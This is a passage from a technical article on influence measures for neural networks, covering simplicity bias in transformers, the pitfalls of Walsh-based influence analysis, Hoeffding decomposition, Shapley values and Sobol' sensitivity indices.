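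Every perceptron of this kind does satisfy the weaker condition that its eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. The eigenvalues can still all be equal, as in the 32-layer example. The condition also applies to individual terms, and higher degrees have many more terms, so they can still hold most of the total variance.

Even where this bias is strong, it does not favour dependence on few inputs. A term's eigenvalue depends only on how many inputs the term contains, so every input has the same expected squared influence in a random network. The theory also predicts that a wide network learns x₁ no faster than (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n, because both functions lie entirely on degree 1. If a network comes to depend on only a few inputs, there must be another reason. The task may require it, or the weights may move too far during training for the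 kernel theory to apply.

Attention may cause transformers to depend on only a few tokens. According to *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), training tends to push almost all of an attention head's weight onto a single token. In the paper's classification experiment, every token revealed the correct label, so a model could have spread its attention evenly. A transformer with one layer and one head still relied on a few tokens, and changing one of them could easily reverse its answer. The effect faded with more heads and layers because different heads focused on different tokens.

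Theory about randomly initialised transformers suggests the opposite. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count how many single-bit flips change the output on each string, rather than looking only at the average of this count over all strings, which is total influence. They prove that if a randomly initialised transformer computes a Boolean function, then at long enough input lengths there are almost surely many strings on which no single flip changes the output. A function that copies its first input has no such strings, since flipping that input always changes the output. The theorem therefore excludes this function, which is the sparsest non-constant function possible, along with parities of a few inputs. It does not exclude majority, which depends on every input but is unaffected by any single flip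 on most strings.

In experiments, transformers learned majority reliably. The exclusion of sparse functions applies to a network of fixed size as its input length grows without limit, so it doesn't prevent a transformer from learning to copy its first input at ordinary lengths. It also assumes that a small constant in the normalisation step, which prevents division by zero, is set to zero. Kövér and colleagues show that if this constant is positive, every non-constant function is excluded at unlimited length.

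### When simplicity leads to the wrong function

A preference for simple functions can also stop a network from finding the right one. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits, using labels from the original strings. They then tested whether the transformers had learned the function that produced the labels.

The best predictor on noisy data can have no influential inputs even when the true function has three. For example, let the label be the AND of three bits, and let each bit flip with probability 0.25. When all three noisy bits are true, the chance that all three original bits were true is only 0.75³, or 0.42, so the best guess is still "false". Always answering "false" is wrong 12.5% of the time, while applying AND to the noisy bits is wrong 14.5% of the time.

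Peters and colleagues ran 3,200 experiments with random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but failed to learn the true function. In every case, the best predictor for noisy data had no higher total influence than the true function, and the transformers tended to do worse as the gap in total influence grew.

Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because for them the true function is also the best predictor on noisy data. Transformers learned sparse versions of both. On the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, with modest noise, the median transformer in 300 runs did better than the best LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. Experiments that use only these standard functions would therefore make transformers look more robust than they are.

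Any learner that minimises its error on noisy data will move towards the simpler predictor, so a bias towards simplicity does not explain all the failures on random functions. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues built a function that had almost the same error on noisy data as a much simpler one. The transformers still learned the simpler one. When the training loss also rewarded high total influence, they could learn the true function, but only within a narrow range of reward strengths. The reward generally failed for the majority function on four of 30 bits at a flip rate of 0.32, where the simpler predictor was much more accurate.

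Swingler's perceptron also trained on flipped bits with the original labels, and it improved. Redundancy in the images probably explains the difference. Many pixels in a handwritten digit carry overlapping information, so a network can compensate for a flipped pixel by using others, which spreads its dependence across more pixels. In a random function of five bits, no other input can replace a flipped bit.

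## Where influence gives a misleading picture

An influence is an average over many input strings, so it can hide how a network behaves on the strings it receives in practice. Each measurement also flips only one input, so it can miss inputs that act together.

### A stored pattern against a random state

In the idealised kernel memory described earlier, with 100 neurons, 300 patterns and dual variables of size 3, the influences on one neuron depend heavily on which states the analyst samples:

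| States sampled | Self-influence | Average cross-influence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.92 | 0.014 |
| Exact stored patterns | about 0 | about 0 |
| Stored patterns with this neuron and 17 others wrong | about 0.5 | about 0.07 |

At a stored pattern, the potential is too far from zero for any single flip to change the output, so all 100 influences are close to zero even though the memory works perfectly.

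When 18 neurons are wrong, the stored pattern's support and the copying tendency roughly cancel, as calculated earlier, so one more flip can decide the result. The average cross-influence in these states is about five times its value on random states.

Each row is correct for its own distribution. Reing and colleagues call evaluations on uniformly random strings "practically useless" for learning how a network normally operates. The remedy is to repeat the paired-flip measurement on several kinds of states and report which kind gave each result. Corrupted patterns are a natural choice for an associative memory, because it has to repair them.

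### Inputs that always agree

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. Networks that compute x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then give identical outputs on the data. But on random strings, the squared influences of the two inputs are 1 and 0 for the network that computes x₁, 0 and 1 for x₂, and 1/4 each for the average. Flipping only one of the two inputs creates a string that never appears in the data, so the influences describe behaviour that training did not determine.

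Setting the output to zero outside the data, as Activation Spectroscopy does, causes a different problem. In an example from Reing and colleagues, only four of the 32 possible strings of five inputs occur. The first two inputs take all four combinations of values, x₃ and x₄ both equal x₁x₂, and x₅ is always +1. The output is x₁x₂.

On these four strings, the output also equals x₃, x₄ and five other products, including x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, so the function has eight Walsh coefficients of size 1/8. For each input, adding the squares of the coefficients whose products include it gives a squared influence of 1/16, even for x₅, which never varies. The redundancy check in Activation Spectroscopy, described earlier, is meant to filter out such duplicates.

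Other methods also give misleading results for constant inputs. Reing and colleagues trained a network with one extra input fixed at 1 and applied eight attribution methods, including Shapley values. The constant input came out as important under all eight, and often as the most important. The network may have used this input as an extra bias, in which case changing it would change the output, but a constant input cannot explain any difference between examples.

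An analyst who wants to stay within the data can treat inputs that always agree as a single input and flip them together. No measurement on the data can determine how much each of these inputs contributes to their combined influence.

### Extending the Walsh expansion to dependent inputs

If two inputs often agree but sometimes differ, the data contain enough information to separate them. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) extends the Walsh expansion to this case.

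The Hoeffding decomposition (1948) writes a function as a sum of components, one for each set of inputs. The component for a set S must average to zero when multiplied by any function of only some of the inputs in S, so it contains only what functions of fewer of those inputs cannot capture. For independent fair bits, the component for S is the Walsh term f̂(S)χ_S.

Ferrere and colleagues give a formula for other distributions, provided that every input string has some chance of occurring. They replace χ_S with

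ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| · p_S(x))

where p_S(x) is the probability that the inputs in S take the values they have in x. For uniform bits this probability is 1/2^|S|, and ψ_S is the same as χ_S. In general, averaging over the data weights each setting of S by p_S, which cancels the p_S in the denominator. When we multiply ψ_S by a function that leaves out an input in S, flipping that input reverses the sign of the product, so the positive and negative contributions cancel.

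Take two fair bits that agree 90% of the time, so their correlation is 0.8. Here ψ₁ = x₁ and ψ₂ = x₂, but these are no longer orthogonal, because the average of x₁x₂ is 0.8. Suppose the network outputs x₁. The ordinary coefficient formula gives x₂ a coefficient of 0.8, although x₂ has no effect. The extended method instead solves for both coefficients together:

c₁ + 0.8c₂ = 1
0.8c₁ + c₂ = 0.8

The solution is c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. Ferrere and colleagues prove that an input with no role in the function always has a coefficient of zero.

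The method can also separate an input's own contribution from the effect of correlation. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) divides the output's variance into structural contributions, the variances of the components, and correlative contributions, which come from the covariances between them. For the output x₁ + x₂ in the example, each input has a structural contribution of 1 and a correlative contribution of 0.8, so the total variance is 3.6. If the bits disagreed 90% of the time, each correlative contribution would be −0.8 and the variance would be 0.4.

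These contributions don't measure how often flipping a bit changes the output. If the network outputs x₁x₂ and the bits agree 90% of the time, the output's variance is 0.36, all of it attributed to the pair. But flipping either bit always changes the output. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a flip has to measure it directly.

The decomposition is also expensive to compute. It has 2ⁿ components for n inputs, so Ferrere and colleagues keep only those with one or two inputs. They tested this on neural networks trained on four data sets:

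| Binary inputs | Largest set kept | Share of the network's output variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 233 | 1 | 0.72 |

The slowest of these calculations took about two minutes. For the 80-input network, the shortened expansion leaves out a third of the variance, so some inputs could affect the output mainly through the missing terms.

The decomposition is not unique if some strings never occur, as when two bits always agree. In that case, Ferrere and colleagues use a penalty that favours small and sparse coefficients, but they say that no established rule identifies one best decomposition. Il Idrissi and colleagues exclude inputs that are functions of other inputs.

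*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes the computation as a difficult and open problem for dependent inputs that are not binary. *NObSP* (2026) applies the same idea to neural networks, solving for overlapping effects together, but its theorem covers only the effects of single inputs.

### Broad on average, narrow in each case

Averaging can mislead even when the inputs are independent and uniform. The address function, for example, has three address bits and eight data bits. The address bits encode a number from 0 to 7, and the output is the data bit with that number.

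Flipping an address bit selects a different data bit, which has a different value half the time, so each address bit has influence 1/2. Flipping a data bit changes the output only when the address selects that bit, so each data bit has influence 1/8. The profile shows dependence on all 11 inputs, with a total influence of 2.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0.33, similar to Tamamori's values. Yet for any given input, the three address bits and the one data bit they select are enough to determine the output.

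Conditioning on the context, here the address, corrects this. With the address fixed, the selected data bit has influence 1 and the other seven have influence 0. Averaging over all eight addresses recovers the unconditional influence of 1/8 for each data bit.

An analyst of a trained network may not know which inputs set the context. Inputs with high influence are reasonable candidates, and conditioning on k of them produces 2ᵏ influence profiles. Masking the words of a single text, as ProxySPEX does, avoids having to choose these inputs, but the results apply only to that text.

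### Backups that single flips miss

Suppose a network receives three copies of the same bit and outputs their majority. On the data, the copies always agree, so flipping any one of them doesn't change the output. Each copy therefore has zero influence, even though flipping any two always changes the output.

If changing several inputs together can alter the output, at least one of them has nonzero influence when measured on uniformly random strings. The change can be made one flip at a time, and at least one of those flips must alter the output. But the strings on which a single flip does so may be rare. Backups therefore cause the most trouble when the analyst samples only realistic data, which may leave those strings out. Sampling this way is also the remedy for unrealistic inputs.

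The kernel memory has the same kind of redundancy at a stored pattern, where only a large group of flips can change the result.

To detect backups, an analyst needs a measure of influence for groups. Biswas and Sarkar (2021), in *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function*, compare four earlier definitions, which all agree for a single input, up to a factor of two in one case. Three of them have drawbacks:

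- **Flip the whole group at once.** This can miss real dependence. If an output depends on whether exactly one of x₃ and x₄ is true, flipping both never changes it.
- **Add up the squared coefficients of terms that contain the whole group.** The function that tests whether three inputs are all equal has no term containing all three, so the group scores zero although the function depends on every member.
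- **Find how often the group could still decide the output.** This is Ben-Or and Linial's definition. It measures what a coordinated group could achieve, and it can far exceed the sum of its parts. In an AND of six inputs, two overlapping groups of three score 1/8 each, but together they score 1/2.

Biswas and Sarkar instead add up the squared coefficients of all terms that contain at least one member of the group:

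Inf_T(f) = Σ f̂(S)², summed over the sets S that share an input with T

For a ±1 output, this equals twice the probability that redrawing the whole group at random changes the output, so estimating it takes two runs of the network per sample. It is zero only if the function does not depend on the group, and it never exceeds the sum of the members' influences. The fourth definition given earlier is the redraw probability without the factor of two.

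The effects of several changes can also cancel. Reing and colleagues altered neurons in RoBERTa while it classified the emotion in a sentence. Altering neuron 700 alone changed the prediction, but altering it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not. Altering a single neuron and altering a group gave such conflicting results in 0.96% of cases.

### Which inputs act together

One number per input cannot show which inputs interact. Consider three functions:

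- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄
- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄
- x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

Every input has squared influence 1 in all three functions, so their influence profiles are identical. The pairwise Walsh coefficients distinguish them, because they are all zero for the sum, while the other two functions have non-zero coefficients for different pairs.

A pairwise coefficient can still miss an interaction that involves a third input. The product x₁x₂x₃ has no pairwise terms, although the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. To include larger terms, the analyst can run the network on x, on x with input i flipped, on x with input j flipped, and on x with both flipped:

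(f(x) − f(xⁱ) − f(xʲ) + f(xⁱʲ))/4

The average square of this quantity is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S containing both i and j, which equals Infᵢ + Infⱼ minus the joint influence of the pair. A network with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so computing this average for every pair is practical when the network runs quickly.

### Shapley values and sensitivity indices

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Each player receives the average amount they add when the players join in random order. For a network, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one particular output and the average output. Inputs that have not yet joined take random values.

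Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, gives a formula for these values when the inputs are independent. For uniform ±1 inputs it is

φᵢ(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x)/|S|, summed over the sets S that contain i

The formula divides by |S| because each of a Walsh term's |S| inputs is equally likely to join last, and the last input to join receives the term's whole value. The term averages to zero until all its inputs have joined.

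For the majority of three inputs at (+1, +1, −1), the Shapley values are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The negative sign shows that the third input counts against the output, which an influence cannot show. Shapley values can also reveal inputs that back each other up, which single flips miss. At (+1, +1, +1), flipping any one input leaves the output unchanged because the other two still form a majority, but each input has a Shapley value of 1/3.

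Gorji and colleagues compute the values exactly from a Walsh expansion with k terms, using a background data set D to fill in missing inputs. The work is proportional to n·|D|·k, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, 1,000 background rows and 1,000 terms, that is about 100 million operations, times a constant. The values depend on the choice of background data, and combining parts of two examples can produce strings that never occur.

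Engineers who study how uncertain inputs affect a model use variance-based sensitivity indices, also called Sobol' indices. The total-effect index of an input is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are known. For fair bits, that remaining variance is the squared influence, as noted earlier, so

total-effect index of input i = Infᵢ(f)/Var(f)

Dividing an input's influence by the output's variance, which gives the total-effect index, helps when the output rarely changes. Each input of a 10-input AND has influence 1/512 but a total-effect index of about 0.5.

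The first-order index, f̂({i})²/Var(f), is the share of variance that input i explains alone. The gap between an input's two indices is the share that involves interactions with other inputs. A third measure, the Shapley effect, divides each squared coefficient equally among the inputs in its term. For the address function, whose variance is 1, the results are:

| Measure | Each address bit | Each data bit | Sum over 11 inputs |
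|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Total-effect index | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2.5 |
| Shapley effect | 0.177 | 0.059 | 1 |

The first-order indices account for only an eighth of the variance. The address bits have no effect alone because they select which data bit to output. The total-effect indices sum to more than 1 because each interaction contributes to the index of every input involved.

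### Cut-offs that invent sparsity

A common way to count the important inputs is to ignore all influences below some threshold. In the majority function on 99 inputs, each input has an influence of about 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove every input, even though together they determine the output.

An unequal influence profile is more misleading. In the earlier variant where one of the 99 voters has three votes, an influence threshold of 0.1 keeps only that voter, which makes the function look like a dictator. But the function's output matches that voter's vote on only 62% of input strings.

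Selecting inputs by influence can fail even more badly on the address function. With 10 address bits and 1,024 data bits, each address bit has influence 1/2 and each data bit about 0.001. A threshold of 0.01 keeps only the address bits, but when the data bits are random, the best prediction from the address bits alone is right half the time.

The remedy is to measure the joint influence of all the inputs below the threshold. Biswas and Sarkar prove that, for a ±1 output, the best function of the remaining inputs disagrees with the original with probability at most half this joint influence. The probability of disagreement is also at least a quarter of the joint influence. If p is the probability that the output is +1 once the remaining inputs are fixed, then the joint influence is the average of 4p(1 − p), and the best guess is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Both bounds follow because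 min(p, 1 − p) always lies between p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p).

In the vote with one heavy voter, the other 98 voters have a joint influence of 0.943. The error from dropping them must therefore lie between 24% and 47%, and it is actually 38%. Adding up their separate influences gives an upper bound of about 380%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

### Turning numbers and words into bits

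Many networks receive numbers or words, and the way an analyst converts these into bits can change which functions look sparse. Suppose a network's output is +1 when a number from 0 to 7 lies between 2 and 5. Here are two ways to write the number in three bits:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
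| Gray code | 000 | 001 | 011 | 010 | 110 | 111 | 101 | 100 |
| Output | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In ordinary binary, the output depends on whether the first two bits differ, so each has influence 1. In Gray code, the same function of the number depends only on the middle bit.

A one-hot encoding uses a separate bit for each value and turns on exactly one of them. Gorji and colleagues use it for categories and suggest dividing continuous inputs into ranges so that they can be encoded the same way. With eight values, only 8 of the 256 possible strings are valid, and flipping any bit of a valid string makes it invalid. With ten such inputs, only about one random string in 10¹⁵ is valid, so influences computed over uniformly random strings describe the network's behavior almost entirely on meaningless inputs.

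When an analyst reduces a continuous input to two values, the input's influence can also depend on which values they choose. Suppose a network responds when a pixel's brightness, which ranges from 0 to 1, is above 0.8. The pixel has influence 1 if the two values are 0 and 1, but influence 0 if they are 0.25 and 0.75. If the brightness is instead drawn uniformly from the full range, redrawing it changes the output 32% of the time.

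Redrawing the whole original variable is usually better because it gives the same answer for every encoding. In the example with the numbers 0 to 7, redrawing the number changes the output half the time. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010) expresses influence through a generalised Walsh expansion for variables that are not bits. Morales constructs a version for independent variables with any number of values and any probabilities.

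When the inputs are words, the analyst still has to choose what to replace them with. Replacing a word with a mask token tests how the network responds to a missing word, while replacing it with another word tests how the network responds to a different meaning.

### What a measured influence does establish

If flipping one input while holding the others fixed changes the network's output, the flip caused the change, which a correlation in the data could not establish. An influence of 0.2 means that the flip changes the output for a fifth of the strings drawn from the stated distribution.

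The experiment does not show which weights produce the effect. For example, the 20-weight Hadamard network has the same influence profile as a single weight on x₁ under every distribution. To find out which weights matter, an experimenter has to change the weights themselves.
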